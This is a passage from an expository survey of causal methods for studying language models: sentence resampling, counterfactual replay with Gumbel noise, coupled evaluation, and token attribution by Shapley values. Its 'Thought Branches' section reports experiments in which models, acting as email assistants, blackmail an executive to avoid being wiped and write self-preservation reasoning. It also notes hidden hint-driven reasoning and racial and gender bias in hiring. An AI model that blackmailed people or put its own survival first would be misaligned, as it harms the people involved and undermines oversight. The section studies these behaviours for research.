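The difference between mathematics and factual questions is consistent with both accounts. A model can recall why the climate is warming and use the same knowledge to correct a false statement about it, but it is less likely to have memorised the result of a particular calculation.

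### Resampling one sentence at a time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured total effects without writing any sentences themselves. They studied DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with an average length of 144 sentences. For each sentence Sᵢ, the model wrote 100 continuations with the sentence in place and another 100 from the point just before it. The importance of the sentence is

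D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A is the answer when Sᵢ stays, A′ is the answer when the model writes another sentence Tᵢ instead, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they move apart.

Sampling makes this comparison a randomised experiment, as it does for the opening word after a fixed prompt. The baseline is the mixture of alternatives the model would write at that point. If the model almost always writes the same sentence there, there are few alternatives to compare it with and the estimate becomes unreliable.

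Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with an older method, which interrupts the model after a sentence and makes it answer immediately. Interruption excludes any influence the sentence has through later reasoning, so it measures something close to a direct effect. Calculations had the largest effects under interruption, while plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effects under resampling.

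For example, one problem asked the model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four for each of the five digits, which gives 20, but the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first. The share of continuations that reached the right answer had been falling since sentence 6, but it rose sharply after sentence 13. Interrupting the model at that point misses the change, because the model had only chosen a method and not yet carried it out.

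The researchers also tried to isolate direct effects between sentences. They kept the text unchanged, stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how the probabilities of those tokens changed. These changes correlated with the resampling results at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where indirect routes are shorter. The researchers caution that blocking attention creates a condition that never occurs in the model's ordinary use.

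*Thought Anchors* also ranks sentences by attention alone. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies this ranking to a related 7-billion-parameter model and finds that many high-scoring sentences are plans or self-checks. This agrees with the earlier attention results but doesn't replicate the causal ones, because the scoring involves no resampling. In the original experiments, attention scores correlated at only 0.22 with the effects of sentences on later text.

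The distinction between direct and total effects also matters for models that reason in hidden states, the lists of numbers inside the network, instead of text. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one of six such states to zero and let the network recompute the later ones. This changed 10–20% of the answers or more in several models on GSM8K, but mostly fewer than 10% on commonsense questions. They conclude that influence often skips over intermediate states, whereas in models that reason in text it passes mainly from one step to the next. But because the network recomputes all the later states, each link they measure is a total effect, so a strong link from the first state to the last could still run through the states between them.

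### Sentences the model would not have written

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether handwritten sentences give a misleading picture. In the main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to wipe it that afternoon. In some runs, the model decides to blackmail him. In a second scenario, it may decide to report private information to others.

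The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this behaviour, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in another run. For comparison, they had the model resample at the chosen point and kept only sentences with the intended meaning. The table shows what happened in the text immediately after the insertion.

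| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The immediate differences were modest, especially in how often the plan changed in the blackmail scenario, but the final decisions differed much more. Sentences from elsewhere had effects close to zero on average, whereas resampled sentences eliminated the behaviour in some cases. Macar and colleagues explain that the model often ignored or quickly overrode a sentence that did not fit its reasoning. Unfamiliar style can't be the whole reason, because the model's own sentences from other runs had no more effect than handwritten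 ones.

This is good evidence that a handwritten edit can understate how much a model's reasoning influences its decisions. It doesn't show that the effects measured for the handwritten edits were wrong. The resampled sentences may have contained more specific objections than the handwritten ones, since the researchers matched them only for general meaning. Resampling also works only if the model sometimes writes such a sentence at that point, so testing the effect of a thought the model never has requires inserting it by hand.

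### Ideas that return after removal

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't deal fully with redundancy or error correction. If a model drops a plan in one sentence and states it again three sentences later, resampling shows little effect even when the plan is essential. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again each time the idea returns. They call the number of attempts needed to get rid of it the sentence's resilience, and they measure the effect once the idea is gone:

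importance++ = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

They applied this to four reasoning models, with 20 blackmail runs from each. All types of sentence had similar importance under the simpler measure, but sentences that formed a plan stood out under the new one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003.

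The formula has a weakness, because it conditions on text that comes after the removed sentence. Runs that never mention a plan to blackmail anyone are likely to end without blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed. Resampling each returning sentence reduces this problem, since it changes the text instead of discarding the run. But the final calculation uses the runs in which the removal succeeded, so some selection may remain, and it would exaggerate the importance of plans in particular.

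The self-preservation statements had a small effect, but the models could still have had that motive. The emails about the shutdown remained in the prompt and could have influenced the decision even if the models wrote nothing about survival. Macar and colleagues describe the result as suggestive rather than definitive because they did not examine the models' internal computation.

### A hint's route through the reasoning

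Moving reasoning from one prompt to another can show how much of a prompt's effect passes through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and supplied the first sentence of that chain, then the first two, and so on. From each point, they had the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

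This resembles Pearl's indirect effect, with the hint as the change to the prompt. The probability of the suggested answer usually rose gradually as the model received more of the chain, and no single sentence was decisive. The hint had apparently biased many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often shows that the model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

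The gradual rise is informative, but its height does not estimate the average indirect effect, because the researchers selected chains that ended in the suggested answer. The last sentences of such a chain would lead almost any model to that answer. An average would also have to include chains in which the hint failed.

Their study of job applications avoids this selection. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate, and changed only the name on the CV, to suggest either a Black woman or a White man. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version, whatever the decision. In a regression, differences in the kinds of sentences in the chains of thought accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, averaged over eight CVs, though the mediated effect was significant for only five of them. The rest could be a direct effect of the name or could have passed through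 details of wording that the regression did not include.

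## Replaying a generation with the same randomness

Rerunning a model on a changed prompt or prefix shows what it tends to write, but some questions are about a single past output. Suppose the customer-service model from the two-token example answered a complaint with "Unfortunately" and then "refund". We might ask whether this reply would still have contained "refund" if it had opened differently. With another opening, the model writes "refund" after half of all complaints. That interventional probability is not conditioned on the fact that this reply's sampling noise produced "refund" after the actual opening.

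The next-token probabilities give only a range for the answer, just as they gave a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for the probability of necessity and sufficiency with these openings. Since "refund" follows "Unfortunately" in 70% of runs, the chance that this reply would have kept "refund" with another opening is between about 29% and 71%. Narrowing the range requires a model of how the sampler turns noise into tokens.

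Rerunning the model with new random numbers doesn't show whether changing a word changed the text after it. In the favourite-colour example from Chatzi and colleagues, the original reply mentions the sea after "blue". If the model regenerates the text after "blue" with no edits, it may thank the user for asking instead. So if the text also differs after "blue" is changed to "purple", the difference could come from the new word or from the new random numbers.

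### Adding noise and taking the largest total

Chatzi and colleagues remove this ambiguity by making the noise explicit. Their structural causal model uses the Gumbel-max method, in which the sampler gives every token t in the vocabulary its own noise value u(t) and chooses

next token = the t with the largest log p(t) + u(t)

The noise values are independent and come from the Gumbel distribution, which can be produced by taking a random number r between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log r). With this distribution, each token wins with exactly the probability p(t) that the model gave it. Replaying a generation then works as follows:

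1. During the original generation, the program saves the noise used at each position.
2. The experimenter changes a word in the prompt or the prefix.
3. The model computes new log-probabilities for the next token from the changed text.
4. The program adds the saved noise for that position and again takes the token with the largest total.
5. It appends this token and repeats the last two steps until the reply ends.

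Once the noise is fixed, the replay has no other source of randomness. Saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take a lot of memory, so Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each position and recompute the noise from it. Reusing the original seed is not enough, because a program that starts in the middle of a reply would use the first token's noise for the next token.

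Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows their totals for one set of noise values, before and after two possible changes to the text.

| Token | Noise | Total at 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Total at 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total at 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.11 | 0.04 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.90 | −0.30 | −0.71 | −0.02 |
| C | 1.50 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |

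The sampler originally draws A. Replay returns A again after the first change and B after the second.

### Counterfactual stability

After the change to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, replay returns A whatever the noise was, provided that the original draw was A. A fresh draw would return A with probability only 0.7. The certainty follows from a property called counterfactual stability, which Chatzi and colleagues take from earlier work by Oberst and Sontag. Let p be the original distribution, q the new one, and A the token originally drawn. A sampler is counterfactually stable if replay never switches from A to another token t when

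q(A) / p(A) ≥ q(t) / p(t)

Replay can switch only to a token whose probability has grown by a larger factor than A's. Here A's probability has grown by a factor of 1.17, while B's has shrunk and C's has stayed the same. Gumbel-max sampling satisfies this condition because the noise does not change. A's total was larger than B's in the original draw, and the logarithm of A's probability has since risen while B's has fallen, so A's lead has increased.

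Top-k and top-p sampling remove the guarantee. A token excluded from the original draw may have a very large noise value, so it can be selected if the change to the text makes it eligible again.

### Samplers with the same probabilities and different replays

Gumbel-max is one way to draw tokens with the right probabilities. Another, used in the two-token model, is to draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose segment of that interval contains it.

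Suppose the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the segments lie in the order A, B, C. The original draw was A, so the random number was between 0 and 0.6. After the change, A's segment ends at 0.5 and B's runs from 0.5 to 0.9, so replay returns A with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6. If the order is A, C, B, the segment from 0.5 to 0.6 belongs to C, so replay returns A with probability 5/6 and C with probability 1/6.

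A sampler could also keep an independent random number for each possible preceding text. Changing the text would then change which number is used for the draw, so replay would give the same probabilities as a fresh draw.

| Sampler | Replay returns A | Replay returns B | Replay returns C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments in the order A, B, C | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Segments in the order A, C, B | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 |
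| Gumbel-max | 0.833 | 0.152 | 0.015 |
| Separate number for each text | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |

All four samplers have identical next-token distributions for every prompt and prefix, so no experiment on the model's outputs, however large, could tell them apart. The analyst can therefore identify the counterfactual only by knowing or assuming how the sampler works.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, object to the segment method because its results depend on the arbitrary order of the tokens. The method can also violate stability. Suppose the probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A has grown by a third and B by a quarter, so Gumbel-max replay would keep every original A. But if the segments are in the order B, A, C, A's segment moves from 0.4–0.7 to 0.5–0.9, and a third of the original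 As turn into Bs.

Ravfogel and colleagues also argue for Gumbel noise using Thurstone's 1927 model of choice, in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise and the option with the largest total wins. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. This singles out Gumbel-max among samplers of this type, but doesn't show that a given program uses such a sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their choice of sampler as an appeal to precedent and acknowledge that other samplers are also counterfactually stable.

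### How far replayed text stays the same

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short story about a Captain Lyra, who reaches a legendary island, loses its treasure and sails away full of regret. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they used new random noise. When they reused the original noise, the text stayed identical until Maeve had nearly finished searching for the island, but she then wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily.

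Smaller edits changed the story by very different amounts. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words, while renaming the ship introduced a rival captain who defeated Lyra. Once a single token differs, all later probabilities can change. Replay also assigns noise to token positions rather than to words, so if the new text gains or loses a token, even an identical later sentence would be sampled with different noise.

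In a larger test, the researchers used 2,000 questions from real chatbot conversations. They replaced one random token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, giving 4,000 edited sequences per model. Replayed continuations were closer to the originals than fresh ones were, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. This held for Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and with top-k and top-p sampling. With Llama, the segment method also kept continuations closer to the originals than fresh sampling did, but not as close as Gumbel-max did.

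These results show that the method works as intended, but they can't establish that the replayed text is the correct counterfactual, because the choice of sampler itself makes the replayed text more similar to the original.

### Replay as a test for bias

Chatzi and colleagues also asked the two models to invent census records. Each record listed a person's age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order. Removing records with no income left 114 people from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They changed one person's sex or race at a time and replayed the rest of the record.

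They measured the direct effect of sex on income by keeping the attributes in between, such as occupation, unchanged. They measured the total effect by replaying those attributes too. In Llama's records, changing sex from male to female left income the same or lowered it for most men, and the opposite change left it the same or raised it for most women. The total effects varied more than the direct ones. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing the medians would not have revealed the effect.

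The researchers scored education from 1 for high school to 5 for a doctorate or professional degree. In Ministral's records, American Indian and Native Hawaiian people would have had more education on average if they had been of any other race, and Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities.

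Enough fresh draws after each change would give the same average effects, so those effects do not depend on the Gumbel-max model. The share of people whose income would have stayed the same does depend on it, because a stable sampler tends to keep the original value. The records come from one prompt run three times per model, so the effects might differ with other wording.

### Comparing models with shared noise

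The same method can compare several models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give each model the same prompt and the same noise, a method they call coupled generation. Suppose an evaluator unknowingly compares two copies of a model that answers 70% of questions correctly. With independent noise, one copy would be right and the other wrong 42% of the time, whereas with shared noise they would always agree.

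Let R and R′ be the scores of two models on the same prompt. The average of R − R′ is the same with shared and independent noise, but the variances are related by

variance with independent noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × Cov(R, R′)

where Cov(R, R′) is the covariance of the scores under shared noise. If the models tend to succeed and fail together, the covariance is positive and shared noise gives a more precise comparison.

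In a test on multiple-choice computer science questions, Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The saving reached 75% for more similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. The method requires the models to share a token vocabulary.

Shared noise can also change a ranking of models when a judge compares their answers in pairs. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with two prompts that each have a preferred and a less preferred answer. A model wins a comparison if it gives the preferred answer and the other model does not.

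| Model | Preferred answer, prompt 1 | Preferred answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, independent noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 1 comes last with independent noise and first with shared noise. It has the highest average probability of giving the preferred answer, at 0.70. Its rank changes because the win rate counts a tie as zero, and ties are more common with shared noise. If a tie counted as half a win, Model 1 would come first under both procedures.

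In one experiment, GPT-4o judged answers to 500 chatbot questions, each with ten sets of noise. With independent noise, Llama 3.1 8B and a version compressed to 8 bits tied for first, with average win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With shared noise, the rates were 0.367 and 0.356, and the original model ranked first alone. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that randomness may confound one model's apparent advantage over another in ordinary evaluations. But independent noise isn't a confounder in the causal sense, since it doesn't affect which model the evaluator runs. The two procedures measure different quantities, and the evaluator has to decide how to treat ties.

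### Changes inside the network

Ravfogel and colleagues change the model instead of its input and ask how an existing sentence would have read if the changed model had written it. They don't need a record of the original noise, because they can use the original model's probabilities to sample noise that would have produced the sentence. At each position, they draw a total (log-probability plus noise) for the token in the sentence, then draw totals for all the other tokens from Gumbel distributions truncated to stay below that value. They subtract the log-probabilities to get the noise, then use it to run the changed model. Many sets of noise fit the same sentence, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactuals.

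They used the method to look for side effects of common ways of altering a model. One of these, MEMIT, edits a small part of the network to change a single fact. Others shift the model's hidden states during generation or train it further to follow instructions. The researchers gave the original model the first five words of each of 500 Wikipedia sentences, let it write up to 25 more tokens, and then generated counterfactual continuations from each altered model. Few of these sentences were related to the intended change, so a precise alteration should have left them almost untouched. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of about 10–15% between the original and counterfactual continuations.

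A second test used MEMIT to edit GPT2-XL, changing the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Among the counterfactuals for 75 sentences that originally placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, such as the museum's founder, who went from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian in one counterfactual, and its founding year, which went from 1308 to 1108.

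Ravfogel and colleagues regard such changes as side effects of the edit or as signs of associations between places and other details. The prefix may have caused some of them, because once the model has written "Rome", it is more likely to name a pope as the founder. The edit distance measures the total effect, which includes changes caused through the prefix. Keeping the original text fixed and comparing the two models' next-token distributions would measure the edit's direct effect at each position.

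The 45.4% should also be interpreted cautiously, because the researchers selected sentences that mentioned Paris and a stable sampler favours the original token. With fresh noise, the edited model would probably mention Paris less often.

### Beckers's objection

Beckers, in the paper that he circulated in 2025 and published at a conference on knowledge representation in 2026, argues that language models do not need this apparatus. On his view, asking what a model would have written in response to another prompt requires only running it on that prompt. He calls this the simple semantics of counterfactuals:

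P(the output would have been y* under prompt x* | the output was y under prompt x) = P(y* | x*)

Everyone accepts this at temperature zero, where the output is a function of the prompt. Beckers extends it to random sampling by representing the LLM as a nondeterministic causal model. In such a model, each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. There are no noise variables, and the randomness is a basic feature of the system rather than a sign of missing information.

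In this framework, an observation is evidence only of how a variable behaves under the actual values of its direct causes. The outcome would have been the same if those values had been the same, but if any had been different, the original probabilities apply regardless of the observation. The prompt is a direct cause of every generated token, so after a change to the prompt, the original run is no evidence of what any token would have been. The same is true of the tokens after an edit to the prefix, because the edited token is a direct cause of each of them. In the refund example, the probability that the reply would still have contained "refund" is therefore 0.5.

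Beckers contrasts this idealised interpretation of an LLM with a literal one, in which the sampler is a deterministic program with a pseudo-random number generator. Suppose the generator takes its seed from the time of day and the model answered a prompt on Tuesday. On the literal interpretation, the answer it would have given to another prompt on Tuesday can differ from the answer it would have given to that other prompt on Wednesday. Beckers considers such details irrelevant to what people mean by an LLM, and notes that computer scientists usually leave them out when interpreting probabilistic programs.

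He argues that the Gumbel-max approach fits neither interpretation. It includes the sampler in the causal model, as the literal interpretation does, but it also assumes that one can replace the sampler without changing the LLM. In his view, its real motivation is a preference for counterfactuals that resemble the original output. That preference is useful for some purposes, but it would yield fewer examples for someone looking for a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different answer.

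Beckers also shows that analysts can impose stability without modelling the sampler or adopting the other assumptions of Gumbel-max. They exclude every token that stability forbids and rescale the new probabilities of the rest. In one of his examples, three tokens have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the second is drawn, and the change makes the probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability allows both remaining tokens, so his method gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Gumbel-max gives them 0.35 and 0.65, and Beckers attributes the difference to a bias with no clear motivation.

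### A reply and its consequences

Defenders of Gumbel-max can cite a report by Corvelo Benz and colleagues that the default sampler in PyTorch, a library that many language models use, implements the method. If a program used that sampler, the noise was part of the original generation, and replaying it does not require replacing the sampler. Beckers himself says that his semantics and Pearl's suit different contexts, and that Pearl's is for systems that appear random because we don't know the underlying conditions. A pseudo-random number generator in an unknown state is such a system.

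The Tuesday example is also a weaker objection than it seems. Every counterfactual holds some things fixed, and someone asking about a change to the prompt can hold the generator's state fixed too. Asking what would happen if the day also changed is a different question, so it can have a different answer without contradiction.

The Gumbel-max model can explain the extra bias in Beckers's last example. Because neither losing token had a larger total than the winner in the original draw, very large noise values are less likely for both. The outcome then depends more on how much each token's probability increased, and the last token's doubled while the first token's rose by only a third. This inference from the original draw is legitimate if the noise was real.

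Under Beckers's own version of stability, the chance of drawing the same token again can depend heavily on the direction of a tiny change in the probabilities. Suppose A, B and C had probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A was drawn, and a trivial edit changes the probabilities to 0.599, 0.3005 and 0.1005. B and C have both become more likely relative to A, so his rule excludes neither, and A is drawn again with probability 0.599. If the edit had instead raised A's probability slightly and lowered the other two, A would have been drawn again for certain. Gumbel-max gives 0.998 in the first case and 1 in the second, which is easier to accept for an edit that barely affected the model.

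A replay needs to use the same sampling method as the original program, so Gumbel-max is not correct for every system. If the program used the segment method or truncated the distribution, the replay needs to do the same. Ravfogel and colleagues can reconstruct noise for any sentence, but the reconstruction supports conclusions about the original run only if that run used a Gumbel-max sampler.

The choice makes no difference to average effects. An engineer who wants to know whether rewording a prompt will reduce false statements in future summaries needs only interventional probabilities, which both sides compute in the same way. The disagreement matters when someone asks whether a particular false statement would have appeared without a particular word. For the refund reply, Beckers's answer is 50%, while Gumbel-max gives 5/7 (about 71%), the top of the possible range. An investigator with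 the saved noise and the sampler could replace either probability with a definite yes or no. A customer who sees only the reply can't get the noise or the sampler from the service, and without an assumption about the sampler can say only that the probability is between 29% and 71%.

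## Removing a prompt token and choosing what replaces it

An ablation removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. Because a language model can read only a complete sequence of tokens, an experimenter who removes a word from a prompt must close the gap, put a placeholder in it, or fill it with other words and average the results. This choice can determine whether the ablation attributes the response to a word that the model never uses.

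### Two ways to fill the gap

Suppose a model is prompted to name a setting for a story about two people. The first person is a *doctor* or a *teacher*, and the second is a *patient* or a *pupil*. Each word appears in half of all prompts. The two words match (*doctor* with *patient*, or *teacher* with *pupil*) in 90% of prompts. The model answers "hospital" with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains *doctor* and 0.1 if it contains *teacher*. The word for the second person does not affect its answer.

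Suppose a prompt contains *doctor* and *patient*, and the model gives "hospital" a probability of 0.9. To remove *doctor*, the experimenter replaces it with a randomly drawn token, which may be *doctor* again.

- **Conditional replacement** draws the missing word from its distribution given the remaining words. Next to *patient*, that means *doctor* 90% of the time, so the probability of "hospital" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, a drop of 0.08.
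- **Interventional replacement** draws the missing word from its overall distribution, whatever the remaining words are. The probability of "hospital" is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, a drop of 0.40.

Changing *doctor* to *teacher* always lowers the probability by 0.8. The two rules give different scores only because conditional replacement makes that change in 10% of draws and interventional replacement makes it in 50%. Removing *patient* has no effect under either rule. So a method that removes one word at a time and keeps all the others will not credit an unused word. But under the conditional rule, it can give a very low score to a word that controls the response because the rest of the prompt makes that word easy to guess.

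### Shapley values

Many attribution methods look at combinations of words as well as single removals. A common way to do this uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the probability of the response when the words in the set S keep their actual values and the experimenter replaces all the others. Start with no words, add them one by one, and record how much each addition changes v. The Shapley value of word i is its average contribution over all possible orders:

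φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_orders [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, and S contains the words that come before word i in the order. The values add up to the actual probability minus the average probability over all prompts, which in the example is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

| Words kept | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *doctor* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *patient* | 0.82 | 0.50 |
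| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the conditional rule, *doctor* contributes 0.40 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.24. *Patient* contributes 0.32 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.16. Under the interventional rule, the values are 0.40 for *doctor* and 0 for *patient*. Conditional replacement gives 40% of the credit to a word that doesn't affect the model's output.

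### The argument for interventional replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional rule explains the model. They distinguish the features of an object in the world, which may share causes, from the inputs that someone gives to a program. In the example, the writer's choice of topic makes *doctor* and *patient* occur together. But anyone can type any pair of words into the program, and setting an input this way removes the topic's causal influence on it.

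Suppose that a hidden cause Z affects three inputs, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and that the inputs alone determine the output Y. Every backdoor path from X₁ to Y, such as X₁ ← Z → X₂ → Y, runs through one of the other inputs. Adjusting for those inputs blocks all the paths, so nobody needs a record of Z:

E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] P(x₂, x₃)

The sum covers all values of x₂ and x₃. The weights P(x₂, x₃) do not depend on x₁, so this is interventional replacement. The dropped inputs keep their natural correlations with one another and lose only their correlation with the inputs that stay.

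Conditional replacement would instead use P(x₂, x₃ | x₁), so it would include any information x₁ carries about the other inputs. The 0.32 for *patient* arises because the word is evidence that the prompt also contains *doctor*, just as opening with "Unfortunately" was evidence of a complaint in the refund model.

The smallest example from Janzing and colleagues has two inputs that always agree and a function that returns the first. When both inputs are 1, the conditional rule gives each a Shapley value of 0.25. This is consistent with the theorem that a member who contributes nothing gets a Shapley value of zero, because contributing here means changing v. Under the conditional rule, adding *patient* changes v even though the model's output doesn't depend on that word.

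The researchers also ran numerical tests, but these add little to the argument. They used linear functions and defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its difference from the average. For a linear function, that is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so the interventional rule was bound to come closer to the true contribution.

The designers of SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, defined the values by the conditional rule but approximated them by drawing the missing inputs independently. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, and they wrote partly to stop others from changing the software to match the definition.

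### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to interventional replacement is that it tests the model on inputs that would never occur in practice. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, credit this objection to earlier work by Frye and others. In the example, *teacher* appears with *patient* in only 5% of prompts, but after interventional removal of *doctor* the model receives that pair half the time. If the pair never occurred, training might not have determined the model's response to it, and the score would depend on behaviour that no user ever sees. Forced prefixes have the same problem, as the earlier discussion of positivity explained.

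Drawing replacements from the full vocabulary makes the problem worse. A token drawn by its overall frequency is quite likely to be a comma or *the*, and a request for a story about "a the and a patient" may change the response because it makes no sense. The experimenter can avoid much of this and keep the interventional rule, for example by drawing from a list of professions without regard to the other person in the story. The score then applies to that list of alternatives.

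Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. They illustrate the interventional rule with a bank whose model refuses loans. They trained a logistic regression on data from an online lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The test fairly reflects what an applicant needs to know, but its result was predictable, because in a linear model the interventional value equals the change that results from setting a feature to its average.

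In their opposite example, the model is only a way to study the world. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional Shapley values spread credit over the whole group and so recovered more of the 40 genes. But a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes did about as well with the interventional rule. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculations took six hours.

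Conditional values can also show that a model relies on proxies for a feature its designers left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received no interventional credit because the model did not use it, but received conditional credit because it correlates with features the model did use.

The interventional rule is the better choice for finding out what made a language model write something, because that is a question about the model. The 0.16 for *patient* instead measures how much that word helps someone who cannot see the rest of the prompt predict the response. That measure may be useful to a company that stores only fragments of its users' prompts.

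The terms are easy to confuse, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the label. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy, and it lists some researchers as favouring the interventional rule whom Chen and colleagues list on the other side.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, in which changing one feature also changes the features that it causes in the world. In the example, the result depends on how people write prompts. If writers choose the second person first and then a suitable profession, setting *patient* makes *doctor* more likely, and *patient* receives 0.16 as an indirect effect. If they choose the profession first, or if a topic determines both words, *patient* receives 0. The model and the frequencies of the word pairs don't show which of these cases holds.

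### Probabilistic Attribution

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each prompt token by comparing the probability of the response with and without knowledge of that token. For a prompt x, a response r and the token xᵢ at position i, the score is

Aᵢ = log [ p(r | x) / p(r | x₋ᵢ) ]

where x₋ᵢ is the prompt with position i left open. The position still exists, but any token could be in it. A language model doesn't supply the denominator directly, so the method averages over every token w in the vocabulary:

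p(r | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(r | x with w at position i) × p(w | x₋ᵢ)

The model supplies the first factor when it reads the altered prompt followed by the response. The second factor is the probability of w given the prompt tokens on both sides, and Bayes' rule builds it from left-to-right probabilities. Write x₍before₎ and x₍after₎ for the prompt tokens on either side of position i:

p(w | x₋ᵢ) ∝ p(w | x₍before₎) × p(x₍after₎ | x₍before₎, w)

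Dividing by the sum of the right-hand side over all tokens turns these into probabilities. This method, conditional replacement, gives a large weight to a token that fits the text before it and makes the text after it likely. An interventional version would keep the first factor and use weights that ignore the other prompt tokens.

Because the method opens only one position at a time, it gives a token that the model ignores a score of exactly zero. Its weakness concerns tokens that the model does use. The sum in the denominator includes the original token, so the denominator is at least p(r | x) × p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ). It follows that

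Aᵢ ≤ −log p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ)

and a predictable token cannot get a high score, whatever its effect. In the story example, *doctor* scores log(0.9/0.82), or about 0.09, compared with 0.59 under the interventional rule. Shilpika and colleagues describe scores between −0.1 and 0.1 as near zero, so the word that decides the response would fall in that band.

The weights also come from the model's own probabilities for the prompt, as if the model had generated it. If the model was trained to answer users, its probabilities for text that users write may be inaccurate.

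Shilpika and colleagues tested eight small models, from 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on seven prompts. They measured how uncertain each model was about each prompt token given the others. In the newer models, tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the oldest of the eight, many of these tokens were hard to guess, which the researchers take as a sign that training had not fully converged. Part of the pattern in the newer models follows from the inequality, which prevents easily guessed tokens from having high scores. Also, a token that is hard to guess and has no effect is not necessarily a sign of poor training. For example, if a prompt asks for the sum of Anna's apples and pears, a good model should ignore the name.

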